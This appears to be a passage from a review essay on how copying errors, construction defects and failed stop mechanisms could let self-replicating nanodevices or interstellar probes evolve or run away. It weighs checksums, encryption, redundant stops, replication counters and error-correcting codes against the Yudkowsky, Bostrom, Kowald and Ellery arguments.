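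Engineers can also leave the instructions out of the device. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a central computer stores the plans and sends each step to many simple constructors, which carry it out immediately without storing it. Freitas and Merkle find an early form of this design in a 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory, which considered having people on Earth supply the information the factory needed to replicate itself. Drexler later suggested sending the instructions to molecular machines as changes in pressure.

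Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a cell, whose nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. A ribosome cannot make another ribosome without those messages. Similarly, a constructor that escaped from its factory could not reproduce.

Sending every constructor its instructions from a central computer removes almost all heritable variation in those instructions. If the computer sends a wrong instruction, every constructor makes the same mistake. The constructors stay alike, so the covariance term in Price's equation is zero. If a single constructor receives an instruction wrongly, it may build a faulty machine, but that machine takes its instructions from the central computer, not from its parent. The plans are stored in one place, where people can compare them with a backup.

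A later draft of the guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), combines the two safeguards by having the central computer broadcast encrypted instructions. Encryption serves a different purpose here, making it harder for an outsider to take over the constructors by sending them other instructions.

### How many errors would get past a check

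For a device that does carry its own instructions, one can estimate how many altered copies a check would miss. Suppose, for illustration, that each device weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg, about as much as a bacterium, and that the devices consume 10¹⁵ kg of material, enough to make 10³⁰ of them. One device would reach that number in about 100 doublings, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If copying corrupts the instructions once in a million copies, there will be 10²⁴ corrupted copies.

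A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly corrupted copy has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing the check. The check would miss about 2 × 10¹⁴ corrupted copies. Most of these would not work, but those that did would also pass every later check, because their altered instructions match their checksum. Their descendants would inherit the alteration.

A 256-bit hash is a longer checksum, designed so that even someone who tries cannot find a second set of data with the same value. It takes up only 32 bytes of memory but has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so the expected number of missed copies falls to about 10⁻⁵³, and there would almost certainly be none. Even an 80-bit value would bring the expected number slightly below one.

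In the debate that followed Ian's post, Sushil Louis (1992) argued in *Re: Evolution and nanotech* that however small the probability of mutation, a growing population becomes more and more likely to contain a mutant, so safety requires small populations as well as mutation rates very close to zero. He is right that the risk grows with the population, and with a 32-bit checksum a mutant would become likely. With the 256-bit hash, though, the population would need about 10⁸³ devices before one missed error became likely, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe.

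The calculation assumes that errors are random. It overstates the risk from small accidental errors, since the 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum, detects any single flipped bit and any short burst of damage. But it understates the risk from deliberate changes, because someone who rewrites the instructions can also compute a new hash and store it with them.

The other assumption is that the checker works, which is much more doubtful than the figure of 10⁻⁵³. Suppose one device in 10¹² has a broken checker that accepts everything. Those devices would make 10¹⁸ of the 10³⁰ copies. One in a million of those copies would be corrupted, so 10¹² altered sets of instructions would get through, however good the hash is.

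Most of these trillion altered copies would still have a working checker, because most alterations would occur elsewhere in the instructions. But if one alteration in a thousand corrupts the instructions for building the checker, a billion devices would start lineages that permanently lack the check. Engineers could guard against this with a second, independent checker. If each checker fails once in 10¹² devices, both fail together once in 10²⁴, and the expected number of altered copies falls from a trillion to about one.

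Two readers of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* discussed the same weakness. One asked why designers would use encryption when a checksum or a fast hash is simpler. The other replied that a device with a corrupted checker might still work, but a device with a corrupted decoder could not decrypt its instructions and so could not reproduce. This seems to be the best argument for encryption. The first reader then conceded that damage to a parent's memory after assembly would make a simple check a single point of failure.

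A checksum can have some of the same advantage if replication depends on it. Freitas and Merkle suggest using it as an activation key, so that a wrong value halts all construction or makes the device destroy itself. Designers would then have to make sure that a broken checker produces a wrong key.

### Construction errors

Accurate instructions do not guarantee accurate machines. Phoenix started his 1991 post hoping to prove that mutation was preventable, but changed his mind while writing it. Suppose a manipulator arm loses a little precision, and its only mistake in building a new machine is to give the new arm the same loss. The fault would pass from parent to offspring, and no check of the computer's memory would find it.

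Inspection might not find such a fault either. Phoenix gave the example of a machine that detects the poison dioxin. To check whether a new detector recognises the right molecule, the machine has to examine the molecule, and its only instrument for that is its own dioxin detector. He thought such faults were unlikely to go unnoticed, because a machine would use its copying hardware for many other jobs. But he ended by asking whether one can build a copying mechanism whose errors are detectable whenever damage makes its copies slightly imperfect, and said the question worried him.

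Yudkowsky compares construction errors to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way without any change in DNA. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he imagines a defect in a lever arm that leaves the arm working but reappears in every arm it helps to make. In his 2007 essay, a robot arm fails to pick up one carbon atom, so its offspring's arm fails to pick up the same atom.

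Manufacturing defects could be common. Freitas and Merkle report Drexler's estimates as ranging from 10⁻⁸ errors per manufacturing operation for the minimal assembler to 10⁻¹⁵ for mature systems. A carbon device of 10⁻¹⁵ kg contains about 5 × 10¹⁰ atoms. At one operation per atom, the higher rate gives an average of 500 defects per device, and the lower rate gives one defect per 20,000 devices. Even one defect per 20,000 devices is fifty times the rate of corrupted instructions in the earlier example. Only a small fraction of these defects would reproduce themselves, but nobody can say how small without a design.

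Yudkowsky replies that such a defect would hardly affect reproduction. He supposes that a normal device copies itself every 1,000 seconds and that one with a helpful defect does so every 999.99999 seconds, because it needs one atom fewer. In the time normal devices take to double once, the defective ones double 1.00000001 times. Their fitness advantage s is therefore 2^0.00000001 − 1, or about 0.7 × 10⁻⁸. After 100 doublings, the ratio of defective to normal devices has risen by about seven parts in ten million.

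If the population stayed at 10³⁰ and kept replacing itself, the defect would take about 20 billion generations to spread to every device, according to the formula 2 ln(N) / s. At 1,000 seconds per generation, that is more than 600,000 years.

He chose his figure to make a point, but it is reasonable for a single missing atom. An assembler that places its copy's 20 million atoms one at a time saves a twenty-millionth of the work, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, by leaving one out. In a device of 5 × 10¹⁰ atoms, the saving is much smaller. His figure would not apply to a defect that made copying substantially faster, as the following figures show.

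| Time per copy | Fitness advantage (s) per normal doubling | Growth in the ratio of defective to normal devices over 100 normal doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 999.99999 seconds | 0.000000007 | 1.0000007-fold |
| 999 seconds | 0.0007 | 1.07-fold |
| 990 seconds | 0.007 | 2-fold |
| 900 seconds | 0.08 | About 2,200-fold |
| 500 seconds | 1 | About 10³⁰-fold |

A defective arm in the smaller assembler could save 1% of the time by leaving out atoms only if it skipped 200,000 of them, still worked, and made its offspring skip the same ones, which is hard to believe. A fault that cut short a slow inspection step could save as much time with far less damage, but Yudkowsky's example does not cover such a fault.

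Such a defect would also have to reappear reliably in new arms. If nine in ten new arms inherit it and the parents keep theirs, 100 defective devices become 190 defective and 10 normal ones in the time that 100 normal devices become 200. The defect then loses 5% of its share per doubling, relative to normal devices, and needs an advantage of about 5% to hold its position. An advantage of 0.7 × 10⁻⁸ is millions of times too small.

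Construction errors also carry little information. An arm can be worn, short or missing an atom, but only a limited number of such faults both leave the arm working and recur in the device's offspring. This is limited heredity, as in the DNA tiles. Selection might make one such fault common, but there is little heritable variation from which it could build a complex new mechanism.

### When the material runs out

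A population that only grows soon runs out of material for new generations. The 100 doublings in the example would take 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. Having much more material would add surprisingly few doublings. Devices of the same weight could consume the mass of the Earth in about 132 doublings, that of the Solar System in about 150, and the ordinary matter in the visible universe, roughly 10⁵³ kg, in about 226.

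Once the material has run out, new devices can appear only where old ones break down and free their atoms. Yudkowsky counts a thousand years as about one generation if a thousandth of the devices need replacing each year. He imagines "grey goo", a mass of runaway nanodevices, covering the Earth. Diamond is much more stable than protein, so the goo would rebuild parts of itself only after events such as asteroid strikes, and less than one generation might pass before the Sun died.

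That last estimate depends on the devices not dismantling each other. A type that could dismantle its neighbours and use their atoms would allow births to resume, much as deleting old programs keeps generations going in Tierra. Checked instructions make it very unlikely that copying errors would produce such a type, but they would not stop a person from designing one.

The resource limit is also less reassuring for a working factory, such as Ian's tank of telephone makers, than for grey goo. A factory that replaced all its devices once a day would go through 36,500 generations in a century. Devices with Yudkowsky's missing atom would still hardly spread, since their ratio to normal devices would rise by only 0.025% in that time. But devices with a defect that speeds up copying by 1% and reappears in every offspring would outnumber normal ones within decades.

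Thomas McKendree (1992), another participant in the Usenet debate, described precautions that factories could take against this, which he thought Drexler had come up with first. The operators let the devices replicate only until there are enough of them, then disable replication before making any products. When production ends, they exhaustively check a few devices against the original design, destroy all the rest, and later grow a new stock from the verified ones. They also watch for sudden growth within the population.

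Starting again from a clean copy removes both altered instructions and construction errors. If each stock grows through at most 40 doublings, no new feature can last longer than that. A fault with a 1% advantage can then raise its ratio to normal devices by only about half before the operators destroy it. The inspection must use different instruments from those inside the device, or Phoenix's detector problem returns.

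### Rules for a design that cannot evolve

Freitas and Merkle treat the ability to evolve as a defect in a manufacturing system, and list design features that would increase or reduce that ability. One of their rules is to avoid sex, meaning any mixing of instructions from two parents. Merkle recommended this in 1989, noting that even bacteria exchange DNA and that this exchange is a major mechanism of evolution.

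Participants in the 1992 debate disagreed about how much this rule would help. Radford Neal argued that sex should not matter to a search for rare and highly beneficial mutations, since the descendants of a single successful mutant would outcompete the rest anyway. Louis replied that recombination allows two useful mutations to arise in unrelated devices and come together in their offspring, whereas without it, one has to arise in a descendant of the device that first had the other. Neal's argument therefore holds for a single large improvement, while Louis's matters for adaptations that need several parts.

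For the same reason, Freitas and Merkle don't want different kinds of replicators to exchange instructions. Otherwise a harmless device could acquire a dangerous ability from another kind without any new mutation. They also advise against instructions that can grow longer, parts that serve several unrelated functions, and devices that learn from their surroundings.

Another of their rules is to make designs brittle, so that small changes reliably stop them from working. Drexler gives a reason to expect engineered machines to be brittle. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces his summary, which says that an evolvable system has to tolerate small, uncoordinated changes and remain competitive after each one. An engineer can change many parts at once and does not need the intermediate designs to work.

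Machines need not be brittle, however. A reader of the Futurismic article noted that some programs keep running after random deletions from their code, and that his own computer worked with a defective disk and a failed cable. *Organic vs machine evolution*, a reply to Drexler on the Foresight Institute's website, adds that evolution happens in the instructions, not the body. Suppose a machine needs wider pipes, with matching valves, fittings and supports. Ten changes may have to occur together if the instructions list every part separately, but one is enough if they state the width once and the machine calculates the rest from it.

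In line with this example, Freitas and Merkle recommend instructions that describe the finished parts, like a blueprint, over instructions that describe steps of development, like a recipe. Altering one step in a recipe can change many parts in a coordinated way. They also think a safe replicator should not be a universal constructor, a machine that can build anything its instructions describe. They quote Drexler's conclusion that an evolvable molecular system would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

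Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, cite software experiments in Avida indicating that a program can copy itself without being able to evolve, if every possible mutation stops it from replicating. Yudkowsky has suggested auditing a replicator's design for this property. For instructions a billion bits long, testers would have to simulate a billion single flips, which may be practical. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs of flips, so the audit could not go much beyond single flips without shortcuts. Encryption is the more general solution because it makes even compact and flexible instructions brittle.

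### Reasons to leave the safeguards out

All these arguments depend on designers continuing to want to prevent evolution, which a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted. He wrote that encrypted instructions are a competitive handicap because a device has to keep decrypting them and cannot adapt to pathogens or a changing environment. Bacteria have no such restrictions and most of them cause no trouble. He expected these disadvantages to lead eventually to nanodevices that evolve.

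The time spent on decryption matters less than this suggests if the devices stay in a factory. If decryption takes up 1% of the copying time, a type without encryption would double its ratio to the others in 100 doublings. But a copying error could hardly produce that type, because a device with no decoder needs a complete set of unencrypted instructions, and a flipped bit does not supply one. A manufacturer could produce it easily. Competition between manufacturers, rather than between devices, might therefore remove encryption, and manufacturers would have to judge whether a 1% gain in speed was worth the risk.

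His point about adaptation is stronger for devices that operate in the open, where an enemy or a new chemical could wipe out a population of identical machines. Their makers could release new versions, but only as quickly as people or their design software found the problem. Another commenter replied that bacteria seem harmless partly because the human body is so hostile to them. He preferred fragile nanodevices because they would avoid an arms race in which replicators spend most of their resources on not being killed.

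Nick Szabo, whose post Louis quotes, thought it easy to design machines that can't evolve, but expected someone to build evolving ones on purpose, if only as "a neat hack". Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found the Foresight recommendations "a bit too cautious" and noted that people could relax them later.

The commercial motive for taking the risk has weakened since the early debates. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, Drexler first emphasised self-replication because he was working from a biological model, but later concluded that molecular manufacturing does not require it. Jacobstein writes that factories could use specialised tools that would be as inert outside the factory as a light bulb without its socket. He concedes that a determined and sophisticated group could still build autonomous replicators, and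 that a ban with 99.99% compliance would leave development to the remaining 0.01%.

The Foresight recommendations are voluntary. In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and encryption. Freitas and Merkle note that the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

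## A nanodevice that loses its stop mechanism

Checked or encrypted instructions make it hard for a nanodevice to acquire a new ability. In a comment under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a nanodevice can become dangerous without a new ability. He accepted that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but his example requires only one-step selection. He imagined devices "built unwisely", which replicate until a separate circuit switches replication off. If a mutation in one device leaves its offspring without a working circuit, they can keep doubling for as long as material lasts.

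Breaking a mechanism is much easier than evolving one. In Avida, EQU took over a hundred mutational steps to evolve, but removing a single instruction could destroy it. A stop circuit may also have many ways to fail, and unlike most other parts of the device, it can fail without preventing replication.

Encryption would prevent the failure that Bostrom describes, because a flipped bit could not disable only the stop mechanism. His objection still applies to devices with unencrypted instructions, and to construction errors that disable the stop circuit and reappear in the offspring.

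The failure has to be heritable to cause runaway growth. Yudkowsky's device copies itself every 1,000 seconds. If its stop circuit breaks but its offspring have working ones, it makes about 86 unwanted devices a day. If the offspring inherit the failure, the number of devices doubles about 86 times a day.

While all the devices are still replicating, a broken stop mechanism gives no advantage, so s is zero. Once the normal devices stop, each remains one device over the next 1,000 seconds, while an escaped device becomes two. That makes s equal to 1, more than a hundred million times the advantage from Yudkowsky's missing atom. The copies of one escaped device would match a trillion stopped ones in number after 40 doublings, or about eleven hours. They could do harm long before then, because the damage depends on their number, not their share of the population.

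### How rare the failure has to be

Let p be the chance, per copy, that a new device lacks a working stop but can still replicate and pass on the defect. The chance that none of N copies escapes is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−pN) when p is small. Therefore

chance of at least one escape = 1 − e^(−pN).

The product pN is the expected number of escapes. For the 10³⁰ copies in the earlier example, p must be below about 10⁻³³ to keep the chance of an escape under one in a thousand. At p = 10⁻³⁰, the chance is 63%. For a factory that only ever makes 10¹² devices, a p of 10⁻¹⁵ would be low enough to meet the same one-in-a-thousand limit.

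Biologists use a formula of the same form for pathogens that mutate to escape the immune system. The version in *Within-Host Stochastic Emergence Dynamics of Immune-Escape Mutants* also includes the chance that a new mutant survives while it is still rare. For a device that hardly ever breaks down, that chance is close to 1.

A p of 10⁻³³ is possible in theory. In the earlier example with two independent checkers, about one altered set of instructions got past both in 10³⁰ copies. If one alteration in a thousand disables the stop and leaves the rest working, p is about 10⁻³³, which is at the limit. With a single checker, there would be about a billion escapes. But engineers could not confirm such a figure by testing, because they would have to make far more devices than they meant to use. They would have to infer it from the design, and the inference would be worthless if they overlooked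 a way the design could fail.

### Several stops

An obvious remedy is to install several stops, any one of which can halt replication. If each fails once in 10⁹ copies and the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, so two stops would fail together once in 10¹⁸ copies.

| Number of stops | Chance that one copying disables all of them | Expected escapes in 10³⁰ copies |
|---|---|---|
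| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10²¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹² |
| 3 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻³⁶ | 0.000001 |

*Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* applies the same multiplication to viruses that need two separate mutations to get past a bacterium's defences.

The stops must be independent, however. Suppose all four rely on the same sensor, and one copying in 10²⁰ produces a device with a heritable defect in that sensor. There would then be about 10¹⁰ escapes, and a fifth stop connected to the same sensor would prevent none of them.

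### Failures that accumulate

The table also applies only if all four stops fail during the same copying. But a device that has lost one stop passes the loss on, so its descendants have only three left to lose. Nobody would notice the loss, because the remaining stops still work.

This greatly changes the result for four stops. Suppose one device grows into 1.3 × 10³⁰ over 100 doublings, and the stops are not needed until the end. A typical device in the final population has about 50 copyings in its ancestry, and each could have removed any of the stops. About one device in 20 million therefore lacks any particular stop, and about 7 in 10³⁰ lack all four, so on average about eight devices escape. That average includes rare cases in which an early escape leaves many descendants, so the chance of at least one escape is lower, roughly one in five by this calculation, compared with about one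 in a million in the table.

The risk is greater still if losing one stop helps a device to multiply. Suppose the stops act one after another, each at a later stage of growth. A device without the first stop continues to double after its neighbours have stopped. If it has a billion descendants before the second stop acts, about one of them will probably lack that stop too, and the process can repeat. Losing four stops this way takes a few billion copies, compared with about 10³⁶ for losing all four at once.

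Cancers develop in much the same way. According to *Genetic Progression and the Waiting Time to Cancer*, each mutation that drives a cancer gives the cell an advantage by helping it replicate faster or resist programmed cell death. As the mutant cell's descendants multiply, it becomes more likely that one of them will acquire the next mutation. In one model in *Mutator Mutations Enhance Tumorigenic Efficiency across Fitness Landscapes*, growth depends on how many of the required mutations a cell has. A line of cells with half of them already grows at half the exponential rate of the full cancer.

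The number of safeguards a body needs depends on how many cells they must protect. *The real war on cancer* reports that two mutations are enough to cause retinoblastoma, a childhood cancer of the eye, while estimates for some adult cancers are as high as six or seven. It calculates that a single tumour suppressor gene gives adequate protection only in tissues with fewer than about ten million cells.

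Some cancers also lose the machinery that repairs copying errors, which can make a cell's mutation rate 100 to 1,000 times higher (Ellery, 2022, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*). A nanodevice whose error-checking mechanism broke would have the same problem. If its stops failed once in a million copies instead of once in a billion, each step towards escape would take only about a million copies.

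Engineers can make every stop a condition of replication, which evolution did not do for cells. A parent would trigger each stop in a new device and switch the device on only if all of them worked. A device that had lost one stop would then leave no descendants, and the figures in the table would apply again. This would extend Chris Phoenix's rule that a parent should check a copy's program before activating it. The parent would have to operate the stops, because reading the program would not reveal a construction error.

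### Kill switches in bacteria

Nobody has built a nanodevice with a stop circuit, but biologists have built bacteria with kill switches, genetic circuits that kill the cell under chosen conditions. These circuits tend to stop working. *Genetically stable kill-switch using "demon and angel" expression construct of essential genes* explains that the switch usually leaks a little toxin even when it is off. Cells that lose the switch therefore grow better and take over as researchers repeatedly regrow the culture.

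A stop circuit could similarly slow a nanodevice's replication, since it takes time to build. Devices without it would then have a small advantage even before the stop is due to act.

Backup parts can help keep a stop mechanism working. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* describes a gut bacterium with redundant parts in its kill switch. With these parts and other measures, the switch killed the bacteria efficiently inside mice. *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* says that a combination of growth-limiting safeguards can reduce escapes to one cell in 10¹⁰. That is a hundred times lower than the limit suggested by the US National Institutes of Health, but a litre of dense culture contains about 10¹² bacteria, so around a hundred would still escape. The commentary also says that an escape rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or guarantee.

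Bacteria copy their genes far less accurately than a machine could copy error-checked data, so these rates do not apply to nanodevices. Selection would still favor nanodevices that lose the switch, because the switch stops them from replicating.

### A counter that runs out

Bostrom's device keeps replicating unless a working part stops it. A safer design would stop by default and replicate only while it had something it needed, such as a supply that runs out. Ellery proposes a design like this, modelled on telomeres, for self-replicating machines on the Moon. Telomeres are the repetitive stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes. Human telomeres lose 50–200 bases at each cell division, and most cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions.

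Ellery's machine would store its instructions in an array of magnetic memory cells with a tail of blank cells attached. To replicate, the parent first physically removes one blank cell from its tail. It then builds a new machine with a tail of the same length as its own shortened one, and copies the instructions into the new machine. When the tail is gone, neither parent nor offspring can replicate. Ellery considers removing hardware more robust than lowering a stored number.

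If every machine builds two others, the population triples each generation, and a tail of 13 cells allows about 1.6 million machines. If each builds only one, reaching a similar number takes 20 or 21 generations.

A counter helps mainly by limiting N. A mechanism that fails once in 10⁹ copies would fail about 10²¹ times in a population of 10³⁰, but over 1.6 million copies the chance of any failure is only about one in 600.

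The weak point is the rule of two offspring per generation. Both must receive tails of the same length, so the machine needs a second counter, such as a toggle switch, to signal when to remove the next cell. If that counter sticks, the machine could keep replicating without shortening its tail. Ellery compares this to telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres and is active in 85–90% of human tumours. Allowing only one offspring per generation removes the need for the second counter but slows growth. It would not prevent a construction error that adds a blank cell to every new tail.

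Ellery concludes that self-replicating machines need several layers of protection, and suggests a computer virus as the last one. When a machine starts on a third offspring, the virus would overwrite the neural networks that control it and leave it unable to replicate. But the offspring count triggers the virus, so a fault in that count could defeat both layers at once, just as a shared sensor could defeat four stops.

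### The fastest colonisers

Bostrom's comment gives a second example of selection that matters without producing anything complex. The example is the economist Robin Hanson's model of interstellar colonisation in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds a colony from local resources and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first.

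Suppose some colonists at the leading edge are increasing in number while keeping pace with it. They could pull ahead by leaving a little earlier or flying a little further each time, but their numbers would grow more slowly. If any do so and their line survives, their descendants become the new leading edge. This can continue until there is no growth left to trade for speed. At that point, on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another colony, and everyone at the edge travels at the highest average speed they can sustain.

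Over a long enough journey, slightly faster colonists come to dominate the frontier, even if they were very rare at the start, because the others fall behind. When the slower of two groups has travelled 10,000 light years, a group that is 1% faster is 100 light years ahead and has had first choice of every star in between. The title of Hanson's (2008) *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* refers to how frontier colonists use up resources to gain speed and neglect the long-term consequences for the places they leave behind.

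This result needs stronger assumptions than the failure of a stop circuit. Colonists must differ in their values or be able to change them, they must be free to act on those values, and the race must last long enough for the fastest to separate from the rest. Hanson accepts that a strong central government could prevent the race if it made all colonists nearly alike before they spread out of its reach. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Sandberg (2018) adds in *Space races* that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, so selection can act over many generations. Probes sent directly to distant galaxies would go through few generations.

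Neither of Bostrom's examples contradicts Yudkowsky's list of conditions for complex adaptation, and Yudkowsky did not claim that devices which cannot evolve are safe. His greatest fear about grey goo was that it could eat the whole Earth and "nothing interesting would happen afterward". But Bostrom's examples do show that Yudkowsky's argument can't be used as a safety case. The strength of cumulative selection depends on the fitness advantage and the number of generations, while the risk of an escape depends on the failure rate and the number of copies. A hundred doublings are very few generations, but they produce 10³⁰ copies, any of which could fail to stop.

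## Self-replicating space probes

Astronomers have argued about mutation and runaway copying in machines much larger than nanodevices. A self-replicating space probe would fly to another star, mine an asteroid or moon, build copies of itself and send them on to more stars. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that such probes would spread through the whole Galaxy, even though their makers would have to pay only for the first. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) reports early estimates that this would take between 4 million and 300 million years. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old and nobody has found a probe in the Solar System, so Tipler concluded that there are no other civilisations.

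Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build these machines. A mutated probe might attack its makers' home world or ignore the limits on its reproduction, and its descendants could then turn all the matter in the Galaxy into probes. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, reports their estimate that this would take about 150 generations and produce 10⁴⁷ probes, which would then cannibalise each other.

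Tipler had already conceded in his original paper that mutation was a danger. According to Wiley, he answered that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight, so they can build in restrictions that make any mutated probe stillborn. Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough. He also compares the probes to human cells. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, one per star, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. If probes were only as reliable as cells, the risk of a "cancer" among them would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk.

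This comparison is useful, but it assumes the point in dispute. By the earlier formula for escapes, keeping the chance of a runaway below one in a thousand across 100 billion copies requires a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁴ per copy. Cells have a lower failure rate than that, so such a rate is possible. But their safeguards evolved through trials in an enormous number of bodies, and a probe's builders would have no such record to rely on. A tumour also usually dies with its patient, whereas a runaway probe would outlast its star.

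### How long a message can survive copying

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how accurate copying has to be for selection to preserve a message. Let R be the error rate per bit and L the length of the message in bits. The chance that a copy contains no errors is then F = e^(−RL), a formula that Ellery and Eiben also use. Suppose that intact instructions replicate σ times as fast as altered ones. Only a fraction F of their copies are intact, so selection can preserve the intact version only if σF is greater than 1, which means

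L < ln(σ) / R.

Ellery and Eiben give R = 10⁻⁶ as typical for spacecraft communications. With that error rate and σ = 2, the limit is about 693,000 bits. At 500,000 bits, 61% of copies are intact, σF is 1.21 and the message survives. At a million bits, only 37% are intact and σF is 0.74, so altered versions arise faster than selection removes them and the original eventually disappears. Reducing the error rate to 10⁻⁹ raises the limit to 693 million bits.

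The threshold matters most for instructions that still work after small changes. If any change stops the instructions from working, as when they are encrypted, altered copies leave no descendants that could displace the original, and errors only reduce the number of working copies.

### Decay without mutation

Biologists call the loss of a message beyond Eigen's limit an error catastrophe. They use the same name for a different process that Leslie Orgel described in 1963. Ribosomes build proteins and are partly made of protein, so inaccurate ribosomes may build even less accurate ones until the cell can no longer make working proteins, even if its DNA stays intact.

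Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, applies Orgel's idea to probes. A probe's tools cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy, and they make the tools of the next probe. In his model, the probe's level of function after n generations is

S(n) = qⁿ,

where q is the fraction of function that survives each replication. The time needed to build the next probe is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − Sd),

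where k sets the overall speed and Sd is the level of function at which replication stops. He chooses q = 0.95, k = 425 and Sd = 0.1, which makes the first replication take 500 years.

| Generation | Function remaining | Years to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |
| 45 | 9.9% | Never finishes |

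Kowald assumes that stars are 5 light years apart and that each flight takes 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and need another 114,000 years for the next 100. They never reach 225 light years. Without decay, they would pass that distance after 45,000 years and keep going.

Kowald stresses that all this happens "without a single bit being changed". Every probe of a given generation has the same level of function, so selection has no variation to act on and the decline is not adaptation. The covariance term in Price's equation is zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole decline. If some copies worked better than others and passed this on, they would replicate sooner and leave more descendants, so selection would work against the decay.

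Any value of q below 1 eventually leads to collapse, which makes the model more pessimistic than its biological original. Kowald notes that cells normally work above a critical accuracy, where their error rate stabilizes. A small change to his model would make function stabilize too. If each generation lost 5% of its function but recalibration restored four percentage points, function would level off at 80%, and each replication would then take about 610 years.

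### Would builders accept the decay?

Kowald agrees that engineers could build a probe that does not decay, but he argues that nobody would want one. Accurate manufacturing is slower because the machines reject more parts and need more inspection equipment, which they also have to copy. He guesses that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most. They would care about nearby stars and quick results, so they would choose a faster probe that eventually fails.

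By Kowald's figures, decaying probes take about 5,300 years to reach a distance of 25 light years and replicate there, and decay accounts for about 320 of those years. A probe that did not decay would finish sooner if its greater accuracy added less than 63 years, or 13%, to each replication. Over the first 100 light years, decay adds 9,000 years, so accuracy would be worth having even if it made replication 90% slower. Accepting decay is therefore rational only if greater accuracy slows replication considerably. Kowald sketches a curve of replication time against accuracy, but he has no measurements to show where its lowest point lies.

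Sagan's explanation for the missing probes also requires every civilisation to make the same choice. A single civilisation that planned further ahead, perhaps because its star was dying, could fill the Galaxy with probes. Still, builders who shared Sagan's fears might welcome a probe that wears out after 45 generations, since this would limit its spread without a replication counter.

### What error-correcting codes can do

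The space engineer Alex Ellery has defended Tipler's side in several papers. In *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence), Ellery (2024) says that Sagan wrongly assumed self-replicating machines must evolve. Error-correcting codes can make copying errors as rare as the designers want, and spacecraft such as Voyager have long relied on them. A cell needs energy and physical machinery to repair its DNA, whereas a computer repairs its memory by flipping a bit back.

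The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has a chance e of being wrong, the vote fails only when at least two of the three are wrong, with probability 3e² − 2e³. With e = 10⁻⁶, the probability of failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹². Storing more copies reduces it further. The figures in the table are for instructions a billion bits long, assuming independent errors and one vote each time a probe replicates.

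| Stored copies of each bit | Chance that the vote gets a bit wrong | Average wrong bits per replication | New wrong bits in 100 billion replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 100 trillion |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 | 300 million |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00000001 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0035 |

Seven copies would therefore probably be enough for the whole Galaxy. But they would take up a lot of space if the probe had to build its own memory. The densest magnetic memory that Ellery considers for his lunar machines holds 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so a billion bits would fill 400 cubic metres, and seven copies would fill more than an Olympic swimming pool.

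Better codes need far less room. The Reed–Solomon code in the spacecraft standard that Ellery and Eiben describe adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, about 14% more, and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. By a rough calculation with the same error rate, fewer than one block in 10⁶⁰ would contain more than 16 errors.

The repairs also have to be frequent. Suppose radiation flips one bit in a million each year during a flight of 1,000 years. If the probe stores three copies of its billion bits and takes a majority vote only on arrival, about 3,000 bits will be wrong. If it votes and corrects the copies every year, only about three will be wrong. As with the checksums in nanodevices, these calculations assume that the repair circuit works.

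Designers also have to consider the whole population when they set a target error rate. Ellery and Eiben consider an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit desirable, and calculate that this gives a 10⁻⁹ chance of an error in one particular bit across a population of a million machines. If each machine carries a billion bits of instructions, one wrong bit would be expected among the million machines, and about 100,000 among 100 billion probes.

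None of this answers Kowald. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, describes Kowald's catastrophe as an accumulation of mutations and replies that codes would prevent it. But even codes that kept the instructions perfect would not fix the worn tools of the machine carrying them out. Ellery's 2025 paper comes closer by adding that precision measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality. He gives this one sentence and supports it with a popular history of precision engineering.

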